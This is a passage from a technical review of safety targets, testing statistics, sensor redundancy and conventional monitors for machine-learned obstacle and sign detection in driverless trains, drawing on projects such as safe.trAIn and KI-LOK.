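Other researchers treat the driver as the reference system. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) points out that this could simplify approval under EU law if the machine's functions and interfaces are similar to the driver's. France's principle for such comparisons, *globalement au moins équivalent* (GAME), requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the old one. The new system may therefore do worse in one respect if it does sufficiently better in another.

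Rosić and colleagues want to apply GAME to obstacle detection. The basic aim of EU railway law is to preserve the existing level of safety, so they conclude that the detector must be at least as safe as a driver, unless someone explicitly requires more. For technical faults, they separately require at least the same SIL as the train's other on-board control and signalling equipment. They do not calculate this SIL from the risk of hitting an obstacle. They also discuss how a learned detector might eventually reach SIL 4.

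The safety target of safe.trAIn (2025), the German research project on a driverless regional train, is "overall as good as driver". Because regional trains rarely meet obstacles, the project expresses this target per obstacle instead of per hour, as a probability of failure on demand of 1%. It bases the figure on ATO-RISK and further analysis, and calculates the probability as

1 − recall, where recall = obstacles found / (obstacles found + obstacles missed)

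If 1,000 test scenes each contain a dangerous obstacle and the detector finds 990, its recall is 99% and its probability of failure on demand is 1%.

That figure is close to estimates of how often drivers make mistakes. To check their targets, Braband and colleagues estimated the chance that a driver reacts wrongly to something on the open track that is clearly an obstacle. A method by Albrecht Hinzen, long used in Germany, gave 2 × 10⁻³. They halved this to 10⁻³ because Hinzen had deliberately overstated human error. Overstating it is prudent when a system relies on a person as a backup, but it makes the target too lax when a machine must match the person. The British RARA method gave between 2.9 × 10⁻³ and 8.6 × 10⁻³.

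The two methods disagree much more about objects that might or might not be obstacles. RARA gives error probabilities of up to 1, meaning near-certain failure, while Hinzen's method gives values up to a hundred times lower. Braband and colleagues think RARA is more realistic here because it includes perception, which Hinzen mostly left out. They report that their quantitative validation results agreed to within an order of magnitude. That is respectable for such models, but adjacent SILs differ by only one order of magnitude.

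These are probabilities per action. Thomas and Conrad instead mention a simple assumption of 10⁻³ errors per hour, and say it would make the targets for perception comparatively strict. But 10⁻³ per hour is a hundred times the upper limit for SIL 1. The assumption leads to a strict target only if it means one error per thousand obstacles.

### How many collisions do drivers prevent?

In *Analysing Railway Accidents*, Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) measured results instead of errors, seeking the share of obstacles that drivers manage to stop for. They could not calculate this directly from a railway's accident records, which list collisions but not the obstacles that trains avoided.

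They therefore assumed that a driver can never stop in time at night or on a curve. At night, the headlights reveal obstacles only 100 to 150 m ahead. Every obstacle in those conditions would then cause a recorded accident, so the accident rate would equal the rate at which obstacles appear. If obstacles are equally common in good visibility, any lower accident rate there must be due to the driver stopping in time.

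The records covered one European region from January 2022 to January 2024. Of 921 accidents, 611 had a usable location, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. Trains covered 58.45% of their distance at night or on curves, and had about 405 of the accidents there.
2. They covered the other 41.55% in daylight on straight track. At the same accident rate, they would have had 405 × 41.55 / 58.45 ≈ 288 accidents there.
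3. They actually had about 206, so drivers prevented about 82 out of 288, or 28%.
4. Over all conditions, drivers prevented 82 out of 693, or 12%.

With so few accidents, the 95% interval for good visibility runs from 16% to 40%. The assumptions add more uncertainty. Wild animals were among the most frequent obstacles, and if they cross the line more at night, the method overestimates how many daytime collisions drivers prevent. Other errors lead it to underestimate drivers' performance. Lahneche and colleagues classed track as curved if its radius was below 10 km, but a 10 km curve is very gentle. With trees 5 m from the centre of the track, a driver on such a curve could still see about 630 m along it, enough to stop from 100 km/h at 0.7 m/s². They acknowledge that visibility varies between curves and that all their assumptions need testing. Four of the six authors also work for Futurail,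 a company that develops driverless train technology and would benefit from a low benchmark.

Drivers' own accounts suggest a much better record. Rosić and colleagues asked 68 Serbian drivers, who had almost 22 years' experience on average, about collisions and near misses over their careers.

| Obstacle | Collisions | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Another train | 7 | 6 |
| Object that endangers the train | 27 | 54 |
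| Level crossing user | 69 | 217 |
| Person, including suicides | 53 | 255 |
| Large animal | 18 | 37 |

Near misses make up 77% of these 743 events. In Danish safety data, which Rosić and colleagues used as their main source on frequency, over 93% of events with moving obstacles were avoided collisions. Some of the survey numbers are estimates because many drivers could give only approximate frequencies for the more common events.

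The 77% and 12% figures differ partly because they count different events. In Serbia, a person who hears the horn and jumps clear counts as a near miss, even if the train could never have stopped in time. Lahneche and colleagues count only obstacles that require a stop, and their method cannot detect someone who left the track in time. The error probabilities of Braband and colleagues describe how often a driver fails to react correctly to an obvious obstacle. A driver may react correctly 99.9% of the time and still hit most obstacles because they come into view too late.

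A fair comparison therefore needs to include distance. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* provides 711 measurements from controlled experiments. The researchers varied the train's speed, the obstacle's size and colour contrast, and the train protection system, and recorded the driver's reaction time and distance from the obstacle. These data can show how far ahead a machine must detect obstacles to match a driver, but they do not give a miss rate.

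Judgement is harder to measure. The Serbian drivers would only sound the horn for a railway worker on the track, but would brake early for a small child. They worry more about a car speeding towards a level crossing than about one just leaving it, and some read a pedestrian's body language. *Beyond object identification*, a study of how drivers assess the risk of collision, also assumes that they interpret a scene and anticipate what will happen. A train whose detector finds every person but cannot make such distinctions would either stop constantly or brake too late.

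In 2025 a temporary working group in Germany was drafting DIN SPEC 91516, a specification of human performance in the driving task, to help engineers set requirements for AI in automatic train operation. Thomas and Conrad think the specification could contribute to a better driver benchmark.

### From a miss rate to a SIL

To compare the 1% target with a SIL, engineers need the demand rate, which is how often a dangerous obstacle appears. If D is the demand rate and p the probability of missing an obstacle, then

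missed obstacles per hour = D × p

Suppose a dangerous obstacle appears once per 10,000 operating hours, so D = 10⁻⁴ per hour. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles then misses 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would meet 500 dangerous obstacles a year and miss five.

The detector is the same throughout the table, and only the demand rate changes. The last column shows how often a detector could miss obstacles and still meet the freight target of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

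| One obstacle per | Missed per hour at p = 1% | Band | p that meets 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Basic integrity | 0.009% |
| 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 | 10% |
| 10,000,000 hours | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 | 100% |

The first row is a rough estimate from the records that Lahneche and colleagues used. They put traffic at about 700 trips a day and assumed 1.5 hours per trip, which gives around 800,000 train-hours for the 921 accidents. Many of those accidents involved wild animals, and some involved stones thrown at trains, so the rate for obstacles that could kill someone is lower. How much lower depends on choices such as whether to count trespassers. Leaving out nine-tenths of the obstacles moves the same detector up a whole band, though the detector prevents no more collisions.

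In the last row, obstacles are so rare that a train with no detector at all would meet the freight target. The band therefore describes the detector poorly, and the detector would still have to satisfy the process rules for any SIL. An hourly limit is useful for working out how reliable the detector must be. Once a railway has set a tolerable hourly rate and measured its demand rate, it can divide the tolerable rate by the demand rate to find the miss rate it can accept.

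Comparing the machine with the driver avoids this problem, because both would face the same obstacles on the same line and the demand rate cancels out. This supports safe.trAIn's choice of a probability per obstacle. But the 1% still depends on the mix of test scenes, since a detector can score 99% on a set full of adults in daylight and do far worse with children at dusk.

### Is "as good as a driver" too lax?

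Taken at face value, the finding of Lahneche and colleagues would allow a detector to miss seven out of ten obstacles in broad daylight. Thomas and Conrad think the finding strongly suggests that the driver benchmark needs rethinking. They also think better data could lead to substantially lower targets, if authorities and the public accept them.

The 28% should not be used as an allowed miss rate, though, because a driver who sees an obstacle too late still brakes and sounds the horn, while a detector that misses it triggers neither. Braking at 0.7 m/s² over 300 m slows a train from 100 km/h to about 68 km/h before impact, and the horn may give a person time to get away.

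There are also reasons to hold a machine to a higher standard than a driver. One driver may notice an obstacle that another overlooks, but every train with the same trained network has the same blind spots. A machine can also carry sensors that work in the dark, when drivers see worst, so it seems odd to base its standard on human night vision. Rosić and colleagues add that responsibility for an accident shifts from the driver to the people who designed and approved the system.

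They nevertheless see no strong argument for requiring a higher level of safety for approval, because European railways are already becoming safer. Too strict a target could also keep out a system that would prevent more collisions than drivers do. Braband and colleagues expect their cautious assumptions to make railways safer than today anyway, provided suppliers follow the relevant standards.

A driver's performance is a reasonable minimum if the comparison covers both reliability and distance. The system should detect obstacles at least as far ahead as a driver would and, within that distance, miss no more of them than an alert driver does. By Braband and colleagues' estimates, this requires an error rate below 1% for obvious obstacles, which is far stricter than the collision figures suggest. It is also difficult to achieve. Röhrig and Walter report that safe.trAIn's obstacle detection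 system performed too poorly in tests for its intended use.

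## Can testing and redundant sensors prove that reliability?

Testing can show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of obstacles if engineers try it on enough obstacles that are independent of each other and typical of the line. That takes at least a few hundred obstacles, and more likely a few thousand. Testing cannot directly show that a system meets the hourly failure rates required for the higher SILs, because that would take decades or longer. With redundant sensors, the calculated failure rate can be low enough, since the chance that several channels all miss the same obstacle may be tiny. But the calculation holds only if the channels fail independently, which is very hard to show.

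### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose a detector misses each obstacle with probability p. The chance that it finds n independent obstacles in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a detector that misses 1%, the chance of finding 299 in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If a detector does find all 299, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. In general, they need

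n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The same reasoning works for a failure rate per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year.

| Claim to support | Failure-free evidence needed | One train running nonstop | Fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
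| 1% of obstacles missed | 299 obstacles | – | – |
| 0.1% of obstacles missed | 2,995 obstacles | – | – |
| 10⁻⁶ failures per hour | 3 × 10⁶ hours | 340 years | 7 months |
| 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | 3 × 10⁷ hours | 3,400 years | 6 years |
| 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | 3 × 10⁸ hours | 34,000 years | 60 years |

Braband and Schäbe give similar figures in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*: 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. They add that so many hours are hard to collect in practice.

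The 1% target looks easy by comparison only because engineers can stage the obstacles. If a train meets one dangerous obstacle every 10,000 hours, encountering 299 without staging any would take about 3 million train-hours.

The 299-obstacle test is also harsh on good detectors. One that misses only 0.5% of obstacles, half the permitted rate, still has a 78% chance of missing at least one of the 299 and failing. Allowing one miss raises the number of obstacles to 473. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for planning a fairer test:

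n ≥ (z_α √(p(1 − p)) + z_β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the permitted miss rate and p is the rate engineers expect. The values z_α and z_β are normal-distribution values for the chosen risks of rejecting a good detector and accepting a bad one. With p₀ = 1%, p = 0.5% and both risks at 5%, the test needs about 3,100 obstacles.

### Why the count is usually too optimistic

These numbers assume that the trials are independent, that they represent real operation, and that the software stays the same throughout.

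Video breaks the assumption of independence, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per clip and ρ measures how alike the results within a clip are, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.9, 30 clips of 100 frames each are worth about 33 independent trials.

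Wiesbrock uses the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs to show why trials must be representative. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both carry out the test correctly, but neither sample matches Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would get 90.7% accuracy.

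Wiesbrock proposes writing down what can occur in the operational design domain (ODD) and how often. Engineers would enter simple frequencies, such as the share of rainy days, and describe the main dependencies, such as fewer pedestrians in the rain. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination, and testers draw their cases according to those probabilities. They can also reweight old test results to match, though this changes the statistical confidence. Ideally, they would divide the situations into classes within which the detector's failure rate is constant. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible in practice, but he reports that even rough models did much better in his experiments than choosing combinations without regard to frequency.

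Even a perfectly representative test measures only an average. In another of his examples, a detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 10⁸. It misses light-skinned people at far below that rate and dark-skinned people at twice that rate, so with equal numbers of each it roughly meets the target on average. He concludes that the detector must meet the target for each group separately. Testing five groups to a 1% failure rate each would then take 5 × 299 = 1,495 trials without a failure.

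Rare obstacles cause a similar problem, since a representative set may contain none of them, as with the snow-covered signals described earlier. Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 is a landslip. Missing every landslip adds only 0.1 percentage points to a detector's miss rate, but a landslip can derail a passenger train. Braband and Schäbe therefore want engineers to weight errors by their importance instead of just counting them, though they acknowledge this may be difficult with large, complex data.

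Retraining breaks the last assumption. Engineers cannot fix a learned detector by correcting a faulty line of code, so they add examples and retrain it. Retraining may change its response to any image, so earlier test results no longer count as evidence. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. If engineers retrain a detector ten times and it still misses 1% of obstacles each time, the chance that at least one version passes a fresh 299-obstacle test is 40%. Reusing the same 299 obstacles would be worse, because engineers would start to fit the detector to them.

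### What redundant channels add

Suppose a train has three detection channels, each with its own sensor and software, and brakes if any of them reports an obstacle. The train misses an obstacle only if all three channels do. If each misses 10% and they fail independently, the train misses

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

This is a hundredfold improvement from three rather poor channels. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as dirt thrown up over the whole front of the train. All three then miss 1% of obstacles for that reason alone, and the remaining misses coincide by chance:

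0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 1.1%

The result is about eleven times worse than with full independence. A fourth channel would hardly help, because the shared 1% would remain.

The channels can also fail together without any common fault, simply because some obstacles are harder to see. Suppose 80% of obstacles appear in daylight, when each channel misses 2.5%, and 20% appear at dusk, when each misses 40%. Each channel still misses 10% overall. But even if the channels err independently in each kind of light, all three miss

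0.8 × 0.025³ + 0.2 × 0.4³ ≈ 1.3%

Combining different kinds of sensor should help, because radar and cameras have trouble with different things. However, each additional channel brings its own false alarms. If three channels each raise an independent false alarm in 1% of clear scenes, the train would brake in about 3% of them.

### A driverless train design and ANSI/UL 4600

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) builds on a design first published in 2022 for GoA 4 trains on open track. The design keeps as much conventional equipment as possible. The interlocking still keeps trains apart, and a conventional on-board controller enforces the movement authority. Learned software is used only for perception, where it detects obstacles, reads signals, refines the train's position and monitors passengers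 at the doors.

The obstacle module sends the controller a signal showing whether it has detected an obstacle and how far away the obstacle is. The controller follows fixed rules. If the obstacle is far away, the controller slows the train with the normal brakes, since an obstacle such as an animal may leave the track. If the obstacle stays, the train stops. If the obstacle is too close for the normal brakes, the controller applies the emergency brakes. When the train's position becomes uncertain, the train runs more slowly until its position is reliably known again. If a vital function fails completely, the train stops until someone can drive it remotely or on board.

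Each perception module has two channels with separate hardware. One channel might use a neural network and the other conventional image processing, or both might use networks built and trained differently. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. If the channels disagree for long, it also reports a fault.

The channels in this design can often agree and still be independent, as long as they use different features to reach their answers. For instance, one might detect a car on the track by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille, so something that hides the wheels would cause only the first to miss the car.

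The railway standards have no method for approving the learned channels, so Peleska and colleagues turned to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products written mainly with road vehicles in mind. According to *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), it uses safety cases and aims to minimise risk while accepting that nobody can eliminate it. The evaluation had three steps:

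1. List the hazards that arise because the train has no staff, such as an undetected obstacle or a missed stop signal, and name the function that counters each.
2. Describe what autonomy adds to the ODD, such as the weather and light in which the sensors must work.
3. Check each stage from sensor to brakes, including how often perception misses something.

Peleska and colleagues concluded that freight trains and metros of this design could be certified. They ruled out high-speed passenger trains, whatever the design, because they knew of no obstacle detection that worked reliably above 120 km/h.

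This verdict comes from a thought experiment, not an application to a regulator. The 2023 paper *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* describes full certification under ANSI/UL 4600 as out of reach for now. Braband and Schäbe had already criticised the standard's 2019 draft for stating what a safety case must argue but not how to argue it. According to the draft's preface, conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. ANSI/UL 4600 also sets no failure rates for the SILs, so the design still needed a separate calculation of its hazard rate.

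### The hazard rate for a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues supplied that calculation for freight trains, using the target of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour described earlier.

The analysis begins with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to combinations of causes. The hazard is that a two-channel module reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. One branch covers cases in which one channel detects the obstacle but a fault in the voting unit blocks the warning. The other covers cases in which both channels fail at once, through their sensors or their image recognition. The analysis assumes that engineers develop all the conventional software to SIL 4 and leave no dangerous mistakes in it.

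They then modelled the module as a Markov chain, which moves between states at given rates, and left the two miss probabilities as variables. Faults in sensors and voting units had very little effect on the result, which depends almost entirely on the product of the two miss probabilities.

For their main example, they assumed that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, and that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice every 24 hours. The calculation is short:

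1. Both channels of one module miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%.
2. At two demands a day, one module fails 2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its inputs but does not affect the final result.)
3. The train carries three such modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track. The rate at which all three miss the obstacle is 2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

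This is almost 300 times better than the target, even with cameras alone, but it assumes that six camera channels fail independently. The table shows what happens if some of a module's misses have a cause that affects all three modules. The last column uses one obstacle per 870 hours, the rough rate from accident records in the previous section.

| Share of a module's misses common to all three | Hazard rate at two demands a day | Hazard rate at one per 870 hours |
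|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

With two demands a day, the train fails to meet the target if even one in 1,000 module misses has a shared cause. That demand rate is cautious, and with one obstacle per 870 hours the design could tolerate a shared cause in about 5% of misses. But with six cameras looking at the same dark object on a dark night, the share could easily exceed 5% too.

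Gleirscher and colleagues did consider shared causes of failure. They expect fog, snow and sandstorms to produce images so unusual that at least one channel will detect the problem and stop the train. For image recognition, they propose testing statistically whether the channels are independent. An algorithm marks the pixels each channel relied on for its answer, and a χ² test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related over many images. If they are, engineers must retrain the network or change its structure.

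This is a sensible way to find channels that are obviously alike, but finding no relationship does not prove that none exists, and the system fails to meet the target if even one miss in 1,000 has a shared cause. Two channels can also rely on different pixels and still both fail at dusk.

Engineers could test the complete system instead of assuming that its sensors fail independently. If the system encounters two obstacles a day, it may miss at most 1.2 in a million, and demonstrating this would take about 2.5 million independent test obstacles without a miss. If it encounters one obstacle every 870 hours, the test would take about 34,000.

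The calculation is also not valid under the railway standards alone. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults, whereas a trained network's misses are systematic. They therefore rely on ANSI/UL 4600.

### Measuring the 4%

The calculation requires a trustworthy miss rate for each channel. Peleska and colleagues found that measuring a rate of about 4% would take 367,702 independent images of obstacles to establish, with 99.9% confidence, that the true rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the measured one. Widening the margin to one percentage point would reduce the number to about 3,800.

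They consider independence the crucial problem with such a test. A person may choose a car, a cow and a fallen tree as three different obstacles, but a network may respond to all three in the same way, perhaps because each is a dark shape against bright ballast. The three images would then test only one part of its behaviour.

They solve this by using the network to define the categories. Two images are equivalent if one can change gradually into the other without altering the network's answer along the way. Testers then draw random images in batches large enough for each batch to cover every known category. If an image belongs to a new category, they enlarge the batches and continue.

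The researchers used invented inputs to estimate the effort because they knew of no public set of real railway obstacles. They assumed ten types of obstacle and at most two at a time, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination had three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, making 330 classes of errors. Covering every class is like collecting a full set of picture cards from random packets, where the last few cards take the longest to find. On average, it takes 52,617 images to hit every class at least once. To be safe, the researchers chose batches of 90,000 and ran five, for a total of 450,000 images.

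That is only about a fifth more than the simple test, and it gives much better insight into the network. But the number of classes is a guess, and a real network could have far more than 330. Wiesbrock doubts that such a class-based method can work for more complex recognition systems. He also objects that it relies on the training data and assumes it is complete and representative, so the method cannot reveal bias in that data.

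Peleska and colleagues also believed in 2023 that no available network or training method could guarantee a miss rate below 1%. If so, a single channel could not reliably meet safe.trAIn's 1% target, and redundancy would be essential.

### Braband and Schäbe's challenge

Braband and Schäbe agree that a learned system's errors should be assigned a probability. They regard machine learning as a statistical model, like a line fitted to data points but far more complex. Its errors should therefore count against the failure budget normally reserved for random hardware faults.

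They show how this could work with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. IEC 61508, unlike the railway standards, has limits for the probability of failure on demand, and for SIL 1 the limit is 0.1. They give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm. The algorithm's share must cover its calculated error rate, α, and the chance that the estimates behind that rate are wrong, 2γ:

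α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125 = 0.05

For SIL 4 the limit is 0.0001, which would take about 30,000 failure-free trials to confirm by testing.

Even this toy example takes complicated statistics, and it relies on the assumption that the measurements follow a normal distribution. Nobody knows the distribution for images of a railway line. A system can also fit its data well and still be wrong. The statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four well-known sets of points for which a fitted line gives almost identical statistics, although a straight line suits only one of them.

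Since failure-free hours are so hard to collect, they conclude that an assessor must analyse the model itself and the process that generates its data. They end by challenging other researchers with a simple case, in which a classifier of any kind is trained to sort points on a plane into two classes. They ask under what assumptions an engineer could make an accepted safety argument for it, and how anyone could check those assumptions in practice. If this is impossible for points with two coordinates, they see little hope for at least some kinds of AI in safety-related work.

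The equivalence classes of Peleska and colleagues are a partial answer, because they come from analysing the network itself. But the method still needs random images that represent real operation, and it has no way to check that they do. Wiesbrock's model of the ODD addresses that gap, though its probabilities are only as accurate as the railway's records of what appears on its tracks. Braband and Schäbe themselves see only two ways to avoid the problem: using AI where its errors are harmless, or having a simpler conventional system block its dangerous decisions.

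### The images available for testing

Public data is still far too scarce for tests on this scale. In a report for Europe's Rail, *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training*, Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues (2025) describe "an enormous lack of data" and use two public datasets.

| | OSDaR23 | RailGoerl24 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Hamburg | Görlitz rail test centre |
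| Sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Camera, plus a lidar scan of part of the area |
| Scenes | 45 | 61 |
| Scenes kept for testing | 7 | 12 |
| Main limitation | Very few small objects | People and bicycles only |

RailGoerl24 has 12,205 frames with 33,555 marked people, but the people are actors, and the train was reversing for safety while the camera filmed them. Only two sequences contain a bicycle. If each scene counts as one independent trial, a detector that found everyone in the 12 test scenes would have shown only that it misses fewer than 22% of people. Finding everyone in all 106 scenes in the two datasets would lower that limit only to 2.8%, and engineers need most of those scenes for training.

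The datasets also have too few distant objects. The OSDaR23 images contain hardly any objects smaller than 1,024 pixels in area. A main-line train has to start braking about 1 km from an obstacle. At that distance, an adult seen by a camera 4,000 pixels wide with a 20° field of view is about 20 pixels tall and 6 wide, or roughly 120 pixels in area. Neumaier and colleagues also left out objects in OSDaR23 that were more than half hidden, which is reasonable for training but removes some of the hardest cases from the test.

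They took a standard detector trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on each railway dataset. In March 2026 they added results on newer recordings from the same project. The original detector found no trains in these recordings. After further training it found some, but it became slightly worse at finding people, probably because the everyday photographs already included plenty of them. It also found no bicycles, but the new recordings contained only two.

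These results are useful for developers, but they do not give a miss rate that a safety case could use. Neumaier and colleagues report mean average precision, which combines missed objects and false alarms over many possible thresholds, whereas a detector in service uses only one. They also regard the choice of test scenes as an unsolved question that developers must settle with the authorities. Simulated scenes could provide the miss rate if engineers can show that a detector responds to them as it does to real ones.

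## Can a conventional monitor make a learned component safe?

A conventional monitor can make a learned component safe if a simple program can check each output and the train can stop whenever a check fails. Reading a lineside sign nearly meets these conditions. Obstacle detection does not, because a missed obstacle gives the monitor nothing to check. In the German KI-LOK project, a monitor blocked nearly every false sign detection, but it also rejected about one correct detection in six. In simulations, adding the monitor to a map check cut the share of safe runs from 83% to 63%.

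### The safety bag

CENELEC calls this kind of monitor a safety bag. It runs on an independent computer and follows a different specification from the main computer's. Its only job is to ensure that the main computer's actions are safe, "not necessarily correct". If the main computer is heading for a dangerous state, either the monitor or the main computer must bring the system back to a safe state.

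Automatic train protection already acts as a conventional monitor for the software that drives the train. It only compares the train's speed with a limit, so it needs no information about why the software is accelerating.

A monitor is attractive for a learned component because EN 50716 discourages machine learning only from SIL 1 upwards. If the monitor alone guarantees safety, the network can stay at basic integrity and only the monitor needs a SIL. CENELEC recommends such monitors, called safety bags, at all four SILs but does not include them in any of its approved combinations. A team can therefore add a safety bag to an approved combination but cannot replace any part of it with one. The assessor must also agree that the network can do no harm.

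### Checking that the track is free

If a network reports a stop sign in one corner of an image, a checker only has to examine that corner. But if the network reports no obstacle, the checker has to search the whole image for anything dangerous. Engineers turned to machine learning for that search because they could not write rules for it.

One way round this is to make the network show that the track is free, so that the train stops if it cannot. The French company CLEARSY tried this for the International Union of Railways (UIC), whose freight and safety director presented the design. As Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes it, the system works in four steps:

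1. The network finds the path of the track in an image from one front camera.
2. A conventional controller looks for rails along both sides of that path in an image from a second camera.
3. The controller checks that the rails are parallel and 1,435 mm apart, with plausible curves and slopes.
4. It calculates how far the verified path extends, or returns zero if a check fails.

CLEARSY trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulation game, and it reached about 90% accuracy. That is enough for a demonstration, because the safety argument depends on the controller never reporting more free track than there is, not on the network. Engineers would have to show that a verified path really is free, that the geometric formulas are right, that the code implements them, and that the hardware runs the code correctly. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?*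 concludes that nobody then needs to justify how the network works internally.

The weak point is the claim that a verified path is free. Henon assumes that nothing except free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart. But an obstacle between the rails need not hide them. For a camera at height H above the middle of a straight track, the lines of sight to the two rails, at height z above the ground, are this far apart:

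gap = 1.435 m × (1 − z/H)

With the camera at a height of 2.5 m, the gap between its lines of sight to the two rails is 1.15 m at a height of 50 cm, so a suitcase between the rails would leave both of them visible. At a height of 1.4 m, roughly an adult's shoulder height, the gap is still 63 cm. A person standing midway between the rails might therefore not hide either one, and the controller would then report the track beyond that person as free. The controller also does not check the space beside the rails, where someone may be about to step in front of the train.

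A real product would have to check those spaces too, which brings back the original problem of finding obstacles. Henon calls the system a proof of concept and says its distances are inaccurate. He also says the method works best for problems that are easier to verify than to solve.

### KI-LOK's sign checker

KI-LOK, funded by the German economics ministry, ran from April 2021 to September 2024. The partners were Hitachi Rail's German signalling business (formerly part of Thales), the companies ITPower Solutions and neurocat, the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS, and Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. They wanted to develop tests for learned components and an approval process, in consultation with Germany's railway authority. Großmann, Kharma and colleagues (2024), in *KI-LOK*, describe two case studies, one on detecting objects in the train's clearance envelope and the other on locating the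 train from camera images.

The Düsseldorf team specialised in formal methods, but concluded in *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb* (Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach, 2024) that correct obstacle detection has no mathematical description. They therefore modelled only the system around the network, including the decision to brake, and relied on testing for the network itself. For their monitor they chose an easier task, reading three signs used in shunting yards. Each sign has two half-discs, and the signs differ only in the angle of the half-discs. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 let the train proceed.

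The monitor uses certified control, a method that Daniel Jackson and colleagues at MIT proposed for cars. The network must supply a certificate, which here consists of the image, the name of the sign and a box around it. The checker crops the image to the box, finds the outlines of shapes inside it, and accepts the sign only if two outlines meet these conditions:

- Their areas differ by no more than 20%.
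- Their angles differ by no more than 20%.
- Neither is too small or too large for the cropped image.
- They do not overlap.
- Both are within 18° of the right angle for the sign, which is 0° for Sh0, 45° for Sh1 and 90° for Wn7.

The permitted angles for the three signs do not overlap, so the checker cannot accept the same two outlines as both "stop" and "proceed".

Real images of these signs were scarce, so the researchers made their own test set. They distorted pictures of signs with noise, blur and changes of size and brightness, and pasted one to four of them onto each view from a train cab. The table gives the results from the 2025 version of *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, which used 45,472 images and three sizes of the same network.

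| Network parameters | Correct detections | Of these, rejected | False detections | Of these, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 40,563 | 7,661 (19%) | 17,440 | 1 |
| 11.2 million | 49,052 | 9,209 (19%) | 3,044 | 1 |
| 25.9 million | 41,598 | 3,805 (9%) | 10,135 | 0 |

The checker let through two of 30,619 false detections. In the first version of *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, from 2023, it let through five of 14,086 false detections and rejected 10% to 15% of correct detections. One of those five images met every condition for a stop sign but did not show one. A tighter limit on the angle would have excluded it but would also have rejected more real signs. Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds, less time than the network needed to find the sign.

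These are impressive figures for such a small program, but all the test signs came from a few original pictures, so the images are far from independent trials. The team also tried a similar check on the network's map of the rails, to catch curves predicted in the wrong direction, but Leuschel and colleagues see little promise in extending the sign checker to other signs and objects.

### The checker in a simulated shunting yard

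The team also wrote a formal model of a shunting yard in B, the method used to develop the software of Paris metro line 14. For reduced versions of the model, they verified that the train never gets into a dangerous situation if it correctly recognises every signal, set of points, obstacle and stretch of track. The full model had too many possible states to check.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) connected the model to the real network and the real checker, because no network recognises everything correctly. At each step, the program picked a video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals, and gave it to the network. The checker accepted or rejected the network's result, and the model updated how far the train could go. The train then moved with a probability of 75%. Otherwise, something in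 the yard changed, such as a signal.

They also tried a plausibility check based on a map of the signals. The train ignores any signal it detects where the map shows none, and stops if it detects nothing where the map shows a signal. They ran 500 simulations of each combination. Each run ended when the train got into a dangerous situation or could go no further.

| Map check | Sign checker | Safe runs | Distance travelled (model units) |
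|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 100% | 6.4 |
| No | On, except for stop signals | 100% | 6.1 |
| No | On | 63.2% | 221.2 |
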